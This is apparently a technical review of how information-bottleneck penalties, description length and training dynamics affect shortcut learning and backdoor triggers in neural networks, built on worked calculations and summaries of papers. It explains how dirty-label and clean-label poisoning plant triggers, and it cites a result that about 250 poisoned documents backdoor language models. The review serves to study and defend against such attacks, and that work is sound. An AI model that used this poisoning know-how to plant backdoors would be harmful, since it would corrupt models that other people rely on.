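Consider ten equally common classes. An attacker picks 10% of the images at random, stamps a trigger on each and relabels them all as class 0. The share of images labelled 0 is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19%, and each of the other nine labels has 9%. The entropy of the poisoned label is

H(Y) = −0.19 log₂ 0.19 − 9 × 0.09 log₂ 0.09 ≈ 0.455 + 2.814 = 3.27 bits.

Suppose that the encoder keeps only the true class, as a defender would like. This takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Images of class 0 always have label 0, but for any other class the label matches the true class only 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The true class therefore gives 3.27 − 0.9 × 0.469 ≈ 2.85 bits of information about the label.

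| What Z keeps | Bits kept about the input | Bits supplied about the label | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned label | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.94 |
| The true class only | 3.32 | 2.85 | 2.51 |
| The true class and, separately, the trigger | 3.79 | 3.27 | 2.89 |

A representation that drops the trigger takes 0.05 more bits to encode and carries 0.42 fewer bits about the poisoned label, so no positive β favours it. It takes more bits to encode because the true classes are evenly spread, while the poisoned labels lean towards class 0.

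At a poisoning rate of 1%, dropping the trigger loses only about 0.07 bits, and the two penalties are nearly equal. The ideal bottleneck still keeps the trigger, but the margin is so small that the details of a practical method matter. For instance, the variational information bottleneck replaces I(X;Z) with an approximation that can penalise two equally informative features differently.

As the last row of the table shows, an ideal bottleneck discards the true class of the stamped images, because the label no longer depends on it, and saves 0.52 bits. A defender would want to keep that information. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained came close to discarding it under Blend but not under BadNets, so real training can stop well short of the optimum.

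### When the object fixes the label and the shortcut does not

Compression can help when the object determines the label and the shortcut only usually agrees with the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two binary variables. The *invariant feature* is one whose relation to the label never changes. Here it is a fair coin toss, and the label equals it. The *spurious feature* is a copy of the invariant one, flipped with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.95, this is the balanced version of Waterbirds, where the bird is the invariant feature and the background is the spurious one.

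An encoder can keep the bird, the background or both. The bird alone takes 1 bit and predicts every label correctly. The background alone also takes 1 bit but gets 5% of the labels wrong. Keeping both takes 1 + 0.29 = 1.29 bits and predicts no better than the bird alone. Without a penalty on the number of bits, keeping the bird and keeping both are equally good, but any penalty makes the bird alone the best of the three.

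A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, shows why it helps to drop the background. Suppose the bird has a weight of 1, the background has a weight of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.95. The classifier gets all four combinations of 0 and 1 right, because the total exceeds the threshold only when the bird is present. But if a new environment has a background value of 3, outside the training range, the background alone adds 2.7, and the classifier reports a bird even when there is none. Training error doesn't reveal this problem, because any classifier that gives the bird more weight than the background can have zero training error.

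Ordinary gradient descent reduces the background's weight in this example, but slowly. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the penalty speeds this up. For p = 0.9 and a particular penalty strength, the background's weight falls to 0.1% of the bird's, while after the same training time without the penalty it is still at least 9%.

### When the shortcut is perfect

If the background always agrees with the label, the bird and the background each take 1 bit to encode and predict every label. The objective then favours neither, even though the background is a simple patch of blue and the bird is a complicated shape. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) observe in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* that reversible transformations of the input do not change the standard objective, so it does not depend on how large, faint or intricate a feature is. They add a penalty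 on how much the representation Z changes when the input changes slightly. This would discourage reliance on a faint trigger, but probably not on a bold patch, which changes the input a great deal.

When the objective scores two features equally, something else determines which one the network learns, and it often favours the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a simple learning problem, that the spurious feature inevitably dominates training when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. Minimising description length, the number of bits needed to write down both the network and the labels, can also favour the simpler feature.

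Some researchers argue that the bottleneck itself favours shortcuts. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) says that colour in Colored MNIST has lower entropy than the shape of the digit, so a network trained with a bottleneck may rely on colour. This holds for an encoder that has to copy features more or less unchanged. But an ideal encoder could reduce every digit to one bit, "below five" or "five and above", and digit and colour would then take the same number of bits.

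Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which the bottleneck keeps a shortcut instead of the invariant feature because the shortcut has lower entropy. The invariant feature takes six equally likely values, −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and its sign is the label. The shortcut takes one value for each label, −1 or 1. A linear encoder can rescale the invariant feature but cannot merge its values, so keeping it takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, against 1 bit for the shortcut. The bottleneck therefore selects the shortcut, and every prediction is wrong when the shortcut's relation to the label is reversed in the test data. Deng and Jia also prove that if a linear boundary on the shortcut perfectly separates the labels in all the training data, and the shortcut has lower entropy than the invariant feature, a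 linear classifier trained with the bottleneck is not guaranteed to work on data from a different distribution.

A shortcut is likely to separate the labels perfectly when it consists of many numbers, as an image background does. With few training environments and many dimensions, some boundary will probably separate the labels by chance.

Deng and Jia tested ordinary training and a bottleneck on artificial data in which the shortcut and the invariant feature could both separate the training labels. These are the error rates on new data with three training environments, where guessing gives 0.50:

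| Artificial dataset | Ordinary training | With a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut has higher entropy than the invariant feature | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut has lower entropy | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut has lower entropy, but the invariant feature separates the classes by a much wider margin | 0.18 | 0.50 |

In the last dataset, the network mostly learned the invariant feature under ordinary training, but stopped using it when the bottleneck was added. This may be partly because Deng and Jia approximated entropy by penalising variance, which is easier to compute but depends on a feature's scale. The invariant feature in that dataset had much larger values, so it incurred a larger penalty.

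The proposed remedy is to ask a person whether the features selected by a bottleneck matter. The method makes two copies of an example, pushing those features to opposite extremes and leaving the rest unchanged. If the person gives both copies the same label, the features did not matter, and the method removes them and trains again. This reduced the error on the second dataset to zero. It works because the person supplies the information that the training data lacks, but altering a feature cleanly is much easier in artificial linear data than in photographs.

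### Triggers with correct labels

With a dirty-label trigger, an encoder that detects the trigger can predict the training labels better than one that identifies only the object, because only the trigger explains why a stamped dog has the label "cat". With a clean-label trigger, the two encoders can score the same under the bottleneck objective. Suppose an attacker stamps half the cats in a ten-class dataset and leaves every label correct. One encoder identifies the animal, while another reports "cat" if it finds the stamp and otherwise identifies the animal. Both give the same Z for every training image, so they have the same score at every β. They would differ on a stamped dog, but the training set has no stamped dogs.

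The bottleneck can remove a separate record of whether a cat has the stamp, since that record would add 0.1 bits per image on average and no further information about the label. But the backdoor is in the second encoder, which has no such record to remove because it represents stamped and unstamped cats the same way.

### When the object does not settle the label

Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the input doesn't help predict the label, and *partially informative* if it still does. They think most datasets labelled by people are of the fully informative kind, because people label a photo of an animal by looking at the animal, not the grass. If the animal is blurred, though, a person may use the grass to decide, and then the background also helps predict the label.

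Colored MNIST is partially informative because a quarter of its labels are flipped at random and the colour follows the flipped label. If digit shape and colour are the only features available, the choices in the part of the data where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time are:

| What Z keeps | Bits kept about the input | Bits supplied about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0.19 |
| Colour | 1 | 0.53 |
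| Both | 1.88 | 0.60 |

Adding shape to colour gives Z 0.07 more bits of information about the label and 0.88 more bits about the input. Once β exceeds 0.07/0.88 ≈ 0.08, keeping colour alone scores higher than keeping both, so compression removes the digit's shape and keeps the shortcut. Colour alone also scores higher than a constant Z until β passes 0.53, so the network keeps only the wrong feature over a wide range of β.

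A training set with a dirty-label trigger is also partially informative. In the ten-class example, the true class supplies 2.85 of the 3.27 bits, and only the trigger can supply the rest. A bottleneck alone therefore has no guarantee against dirty-label backdoors.

### Adding invariance across environments

Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), whose developers created Colored MNIST to test it. IRM needs training data from several environments, such as photographs from different places. It aims to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. In Colored MNIST, colour fails this test because it agrees with the label more often in one training environment than in the other, while shape passes because it agrees equally often in both. Among the representations that pass and predict well enough, the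 combined method picks the one with the lowest entropy.

Their theorems concern linear models, and what they guarantee depends on which feature values occur in training. If the invariant features can take values at test time that never occurred in training, no method can guarantee success in classification. Several boundaries fit the training data equally well, and they disagree about the new values. If the training data covers all the values of the invariant features, the results for classification are as follows:

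| Invariant features | Training covers the spurious features' values | Ordinary training | IRM | Bottleneck alone | Bottleneck with IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | Yes | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Fully informative | No | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Partially informative | Yes | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| Partially informative | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

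"Works" means that the method reaches the lowest possible worst-case error over all environments. The clearest proof is the one for the second row, which assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. A classifier that gives the spurious features any weight passes some of that noise into its output, which raises the output's entropy without reducing errors. Minimising entropy therefore sets that weight to zero. The linear-plus-noise assumption excludes the perfect shortcuts in Deng and Jia's counterexamples, where the spurious features have less variety than the invariant ones.

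The main proof for partially informative features covers linear regression and requires more than twice as many environments as the input has dimensions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so applying the proof literally would require more than 6,144 environments. For images, experiments therefore support the combination better than the theorem does.

Ahuja and colleagues tested accuracy on two versions of Colored MNIST and two sets of photographs, Terra Incognita and COCO. One version of Colored MNIST has no label noise, so the digit fully determines the label. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different locations, and the COCO test uses photographs of everyday objects.

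| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck alone | IRM | Bottleneck with IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST without label noise | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The pattern mostly fits the theory. The bottleneck helps where the object determines the label, and invariance accounts for most of the improvement on the original Colored MNIST. The bottleneck raised accuracy there only to 50.2%, and guessing would score 50%, so the penalty may have stopped the network from following the colour without teaching it the digits. Deng and Jia, using the same recipe for the data, found no improvement from the bottleneck alone, as accuracy was 9.9% with or without it. In their tests, the bottleneck and invariance together scored 43.8%, with a standard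 deviation of 12.5 points, and their own method scored 60.0%.

Combining IRM with a bottleneck is also less dependable than the theory suggests. On an artificial cow-and-camel task with fully informative features, the combination's error was zero with three training environments but 0.43 with six, while the error of the bottleneck alone stayed at 0.02. Ahuja and colleagues attribute a similar shortfall on COCO to tuning. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports further experimental support for adding a bottleneck to IRM.

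Invariance does little against a typical backdoor. Suppose a defender has data from two sources, one with a poisoning rate of 10% and the other 1%, and the same trigger and target label in both. A picture of a dog is labelled "dog" 90% of the time in one source and 99% in the other, so the true class fails a strict test of invariance. The true class and the trigger together pass the test, because they predict every label in both sources. Adding a third source without triggered images would not change this, since it contains no evidence about the trigger. The defender would need a source in which triggered images have their correct labels, and anyone who can produce such images already knows the trigger.

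### The case for keeping every predictive signal

Jeong, Yu and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023) that a robust representation should contain every signal related to the label, not just the smallest set sufficient to predict it. Suppose a bird's beak, feet and plumage each identify it. A bottleneck may keep only the beak, because the feet and plumage add no information about the label once the beak is known. The network then fails on a photograph in which a leaf hides the beak, even though the feet and plumage are still visible.

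The problem can be modelled as a game between the encoder and an adversary who corrupts the input X into X̂. The adversary tries to minimise I(Ẑ;Y), the information that the representation Ẑ of the corrupted input carries about the label Y, but must preserve the input's own information about the label, so that I(X̂;Y) = I(X;Y). If several signals in the input are each sufficient to predict the label and the encoder uses only one, the adversary can erase that one and leave the others, so only an encoder that uses all of them is safe.

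Solving this game directly is impractical, so Jeong and colleagues introduce a second representation, Zₙ, for everything in the input that is unrelated to the label. The two representations together must be able to reconstruct the input, and Zₙ must carry no information about the label. Any signal related to the label must therefore go into Z, even if Z already contains enough to predict the label. The penalty on I(X;Z) remains, and now keeps irrelevant details out of Z. An earlier method, DisenIB, reconstructs the input from Zₙ and the label instead of from Zₙ and Z. Jeong and colleagues point out that this allows Z to contain only a few shortcuts even at the optimum, because the reconstruction doesn't depend on Z.

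The paper gives a short proof that the scheme preserves all the information about the label. The proof assumes that Ẑ and Ẑₙ together determine the corrupted input, that Ẑₙ is independent of the label, and that Ẑ and Ẑₙ are independent of each other. Since the pair determines the input, it carries all of I(X;Y), and since Ẑₙ carries none of that information, Ẑ must carry all of it.

The last step of the proof needs a stronger assumption. Let the input be two fair coin tosses, let the label record whether they differ, and put one toss in Ẑ and the other in Ẑₙ. All three conditions hold, and the input determines the label, but neither toss alone carries any information about the label. The proof works if Ẑₙ is independent of the pair formed by Ẑ and the label. Otherwise, information about the label can be split between the two representations so that a classifier that receives only one of them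 can't use it.

Jeong and colleagues would keep every signal, including the background. In the balanced Waterbirds example, the bottleneck instead drops the background, because a separate record of it takes 0.29 bits and adds nothing to the prediction. Keeping both signals is a good precaution if one might disappear, since the network can still use the bird when the background is missing. It helps less when the signals conflict. A classifier trained on Colored MNIST with both shape and colour in Z should follow the colour whenever they disagree, because the colour is right in three out of four such cases in the training data with 90% agreement.

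A dirty-label trigger causes this kind of conflict. A rich representation may well contain both the stop sign and the yellow square, but the classifier has learned from the training data to rely on the square. A rule that keeps every signal related to the training labels will also keep the square.

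## Why networks learn the simplest predictive feature first

A network usually learns a blue background before it learns the shape of a bird, even when both predict the label equally well. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. An information bottleneck gives no reason to prefer either feature, but one possible explanation is that a classifier that uses the background takes fewer bits to describe.

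### Description length

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit the labels by sending a classifier and then whatever extra bits the receiver needs to correct its predictions. The *description length* is the total:

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier p, and p(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability that it gives to the recorded label of image i. A label that the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one that it gives a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3 bits.

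The sender pays for the classifier once but pays for every label. With N training examples, the average total is

L(p) + N × (H + D),

where H is the uncertainty per label that even the best possible classifier would leave, and D is the number of bits per label that p wastes by predicting less well than that. H is the same for every classifier, so only L(p) and D affect the choice.

Take an invented example. A shortcut model costs 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label. A robust model costs 2,000 bits and wastes none. Leaving out H, the totals are:

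| Training examples | Shortcut model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 6,000 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 15,200 bits | 2,000 bits |

The two models' total description lengths are equal at (2,000 − 200)/0.3 = 6,000 examples. If the shortcut were more reliable and used only 0.1 extra bits per label, they would be equal at 18,000. If it were perfect, they would never be equal, because the robust model would take more bits to describe and save none on the labels. More data therefore helps only if some of it contradicts the shortcut. The bottleneck ranks a perfect shortcut and the real feature equally, but description length favours the shortcut.

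Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict which features neural networks learn. A learner that minimises description length starts with a simple shortcut and switches to a more complex, robust feature once it has enough data. Collecting images from more varied places makes the shortcut less reliable, so the learner switches with less data.

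With still more data, the learner may switch again to a complex rule that uses clues about where each image came from. For example, small marks left by different cameras might reveal where a photograph was taken, and the location might reveal which background goes with which bird. Such a rule fits the training data better than a rule based on the bird alone, but it can fail on photographs from new locations. A learner may therefore be robust only when the amount of training data is between a minimum and a maximum.

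### Predicting when a network changes features

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) with *prequential coding*. They trained a network on a few examples, used it to encode the next block of labels, retrained it on everything so far, and repeated this with larger blocks. The receiver can run the same training, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights. The early networks predict badly, so encoding labels with them takes more bits than encoding the same labels with the final network. The total of these extra bits is the estimate of L(p). By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

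In one experiment, researchers made a separate estimate for each feature in a version of Colored MNIST, shuffling the other features so that only one could predict the label. They used these estimates to calculate the dataset size at which networks should switch from relying on one feature to relying on another. They then trained ordinary networks with all the features available and recorded the size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

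In one experiment, the digit determined the label and the colour agreed with it 75% of the time. Encoding the labels using colour therefore took 0.81 more bits per label than using the digit. Networks with little training data relied on colour, and networks with more data relied on the digit. When the experimenters made colour less reliable, networks needed less training data to switch to the digit, as the theory predicts.

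In the other experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit left 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Half of the images came from each of two environments. Red meant "five or above" in one and "below five" in the other, so colour alone was useless. But the rightmost column of pixels in each image held a watermark, picked from 50 patterns belonging to that image's environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label exactly, even if it had been flipped. The networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. A larger set of patterns, which takes longer to memorise, delayed the switch.

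Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the networks had only two hidden layers and the images were 32 pixels wide. The theory compares models that each use a separate feature, so it predicts sudden switches, but the real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point. Features in photographs overlap more than a digit and a watermark do, so networks trained on photographs may normally use mixtures.

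The method is also somewhat circular, because it measures a feature's simplicity by how fast a network learns it. The experiment shows that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when it has both. It does not explain why a network learns a colour faster than a shape.

### When a trigger pays for itself

In a second invented example, a classifier already recognises objects, and adding a rule for a trigger takes 100 extra bits. The rule saves 3 bits on each poisoned example, because without it the classifier would give the wrong label a low probability. The savings therefore match the added bits after about 33 poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that takes about 3,300 training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, of which 500 would be poisoned, so the rule would add 100 bits and save 1,500.

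A defender could multiply the penalty on complexity by ten. The trigger rule would then carry a penalty of 1,000 bits and need about 33,000 examples to save that many, which is still fewer than CIFAR-10 contains. The higher penalty would also exclude an equally rare genuine pattern, such as an unusual breed of dog, if it took as many bits to describe and saved as many. Pruning a network can harm rare groups in a similar way. In the earlier example, the same tenfold increase would mean that the robust model replaced the shortcut at 60,000 examples instead of 6,000. A penalty on complexity can therefore keep out a rare trigger while also keeping the network reliant on a common shortcut.

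This calculation depends on the number of poisoned examples, not the poisoning rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

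Description length is probably only part of the explanation. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned examples in each training batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, and description length does not reflect the number of steps.

Networks also learn rare patterns that hardly help them predict the training labels. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels correct. One to three images with the pattern, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000, were enough for the networks to associate it with the class. The association was strongest when the pattern was random noise spread over the whole image. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

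This effect is much weaker than a working backdoor. Yang and colleagues counted the test images for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of the associated class by more than 0.1, which may not change the predicted class. Accuracy on marked images of other classes fell noticeably further only with about 10 to 100 marked training images. Zeng and colleagues found that a reliable clean-label backdoor needs far more poisoned images or a carefully optimised trigger.

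Natural features can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues took photographs labelled by object and setting, and removed every training image with a certain setting, such as autumn. They then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that object. They also cite a face classifier whose training set had a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. It became more likely to label anyone in front of a pink background as Tony Blair.

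Once a network can recognise a class, a pattern that appears only on correctly labelled examples adds no information about the label, so a learner that minimised description length would gain nothing by including it. Networks learn the pattern anyway, so the cause must be the way they are trained.

### How a shortcut gets ahead during training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* follows this process step by step for a two-layer network. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (XOR), so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

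At first, the weights for the shortcut and the XOR rule both grow exponentially. But the shortcut has a head start because the third entry is correlated with the label on its own, and this head start increases with the square root of the input length. The network soon classifies most examples confidently from the shortcut. SGD makes large adjustments only for examples that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence, so most examples now have little effect on the weights, and the weights for the XOR rule almost stop growing.

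The network's accuracy is then close to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and close to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut. The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network eventually learned the XOR rule but kept the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

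A simplified calculation for one neuron shows how much the exceptions matter. Once the network relies on the shortcut, the XOR rule grows at a rate proportional to

2q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q),

where q is the share of exceptions. This is about 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so the rule grows about a third as fast when exceptions are five times rarer.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies learning order with the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays constant during training. If the loss is squared error, the error then splits into independent patterns that each shrink as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's,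 63% of the second pattern remains when 99% of the first has gone.

For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that features of larger groups of examples tend to have larger eigenvalues. In Waterbirds, the network should therefore learn the features of birds on their usual backgrounds first. These features also keep more influence after training if the images within each group vary. For example, one group might hold 45% of the examples and another 5%, with the groups pointing in unrelated directions at equal distances from zero. If the average variance is 0.5, the two groups' features end up with weights of 0.47 and 0.09. If it is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, because almost identical examples are easy to fit even when there are few of them.

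To test the theory on photographs, Lim and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. The kernel's fastest-learned patterns matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. Their test with patches on MNIST digits is more convincing. Larger patches matched the fastest-learned patterns better, which fits Abad and colleagues' finding that trigger size matters more than poisoning rate.

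Noise affects learning order too. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that a two-layer network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature early in training if that feature is much less noisy than the real one, even when the real feature predicts the label better. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that, in a kernel model, the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if that feature is strong enough to make up for the examples in which it is wrong.

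Networks may learn common patterns first, and common patterns in nature may also tend to be simple. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, raises this possibility. Lim and colleagues' result on group size fits this explanation. But a trigger can appear in only 1% of images, and networks often fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

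Learning a shortcut first does not always prevent a network from learning the real feature. In a 2020 test, each image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the most important components of networks trained on this task do respond to the photograph, so a network's representation can contain a feature that does not affect its answers.

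Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied the difficulty of both the real feature and the shortcut. In one task, the label was the product of ten entries, each +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of four others. Simpler shortcuts slowed the learning of the real feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the real feature slowed it. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the real feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, but the shortcut remained in their representations. With limited data, the delay made the networks perform worse.

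### Why a penalty on weights can favour the shortcut

Many training methods penalise large weights to discourage overfitting. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out how this penalty affects reliance on a spurious feature. They measure reliance by replacing the object in an image, for instance putting a truck on a boat's background, and checking how closely the model's output still follows the label "boat". On average, a linear model trained on enough data shows no such reliance without a penalty, but a moderate penalty creates it.

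Two correlated numbers are enough to show why. Suppose that the label equals the core feature, that the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and that both have a variance of 1. With a penalty of strength τ on squared weights, the best weights are

core: (0.19 + τ) / ((1 + τ)² − 0.81)
spurious: 0.9τ / ((1 + τ)² − 0.81).

| Penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight as a share of core weight |
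|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 88% |

The penalty favours dividing the weight between the two features, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. Under a very strong penalty, both weights shrink towards zero, and so does reliance as Bombari and Mondelli measure it. But this shrinkage does not help a classifier that uses only the sign of the total, because the spurious feature's weight keeps rising relative to the other feature's.

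Bombari and Mondelli also proved, under some conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is positive and increasing. Someone who tunes the penalty on test data that resembles the training data will therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature. This reliance is sensible for such data, since the background helps predict the label there.

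Removing the penalty is not enough to stop a large network from relying on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli analysed networks with a very wide, random first layer, in which only the last layer learns. Even without a penalty, these networks behave like a linear model that has one. The strength of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function, which transforms each neuron's output. In one experiment, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 with tanh, a common curved function, and the network relied on the spurious feature. With a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and reliance was close to zero.

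Yang and colleagues found that a weight penalty had the opposite effect on rare patterns. At a suitable strength, it weakened the association with the marked class with little loss of accuracy, and so did adding random noise to the images. Neither method removed the association completely. The two results are compatible because a feature that appears in only a few examples does little to reduce the total error, so a penalty can outweigh the benefit of using it, while a common feature that is correlated with the real one lets the network reduce the penalty by spreading weight across both. In the invented examples, the higher penalty on complexity had the same two effects. The collapse in worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues saw under a strong weight penalty is another case in which the penalty favoured a common shortcut.

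Penalising the size of weights is only a rough substitute for penalising description length. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that a small weight can hold a lot of information if it has many digits. In their code, a weight of 0.1 has a short encoding because it equals 1/10, while the smaller 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1,117/50,000. They started with networks that predicted sequences of matched brackets perfectly, then let a search algorithm alter them under different penalties. The test loss ended 0.1% above the optimum with a penalty on description length, 7.5% above it with a penalty on absolute weights, and 10.7% above it with a penalty on squared weights.

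The search used random mutation and selection because gradient descent cannot minimise this kind of description length directly. The networks were also tiny compared with typical image classifiers. Even a practical version would not remove shortcuts by itself, because minimising description length favours a simple shortcut that predicts the labels perfectly.

### Early learning as a warning sign

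A defender can watch which examples a network fits first and look for what they have in common. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that spurious features harm a model only when they are easier to learn than the real ones, and proposes looking for them early in training. Some defences use early learning to train a second model that captures the bias.

Some features are easy to learn and also correct. A network that sorts lemons from limes will probably learn colour first, and colour is a good way to tell them apart. A network trained on Colored MNIST also learns colour first, but there it is the wrong feature. The defender cannot distinguish the two cases by learning speed, and has to know, from other data or from knowledge of the task, whether colour will still predict the label where the classifier will be used.

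Networks can also learn harmful features late. The watermarks that Marty and colleagues used were harder to learn than the digits, yet networks with enough data came to rely on the watermarks. Qiu and colleagues built features made of steps, where learning one step helps with the next. Networks learned the real feature and the shortcut at the same time. Qiu and colleagues showed that methods that depend on an early stage when only the shortcut has been learned can fail completely in this case.

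## Training with an information bottleneck penalty

Nobody can calculate I(X;Z) exactly for a large image network, so training with an information bottleneck requires a substitute. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a common one, the variational information bottleneck (VIB). It adds noise to the representation and penalises the encoder when its signal stands out from the noise.

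### How VIB works

An ordinary encoder turns an image into one fixed vector. A VIB encoder outputs two vectors of the same length, a list of means μ and a list of standard deviations σ. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. The encoder computes μ and σ from the image.
2. The program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each entry and sets z = μ + σε.
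3. A classifier predicts the label from z.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the classifier to reduce the loss.

The loss for an image x with label y is

−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, where q(y|z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. The second term is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here p(z|x) is the normal distribution with the image's own μ and σ, and r(z) is a reference distribution that is the same for every image, usually the standard normal. With that choice, the divergence is

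½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

with one term for each entry of z. Suppose that z has three entries:

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the total of 4.25 nats is 6.1 bits. The first entry has a large penalty because its mean is far from zero and has little noise around it, so the classifier can read it precisely. The third entry has no penalty because it is pure noise and carries no information about the image. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.105 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty adds another 0.043 nats.

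Averaged over all images, the KL divergence equals

I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)),

where p(z) is the overall distribution of z. The second term cannot be negative, so the penalty is never smaller than the mutual information. It also depends on how well the representations as a whole fit the reference distribution, which is why VIB can penalise two equally informative features differently.

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues reduced the test error from 1.38% to 1.13% with β = 0.001. For ImageNet, they put a VIB encoder on top of features from a pretrained network. With β = 0.01, accuracy was 80.12% and the representation held about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, accuracy was 78.87% and the representation held over 10,000 bits. The pretrained network scored 80.4%, so the VIB model came within 0.3 percentage points of it while keeping very little information about the image.

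### The penalty on a rare trigger

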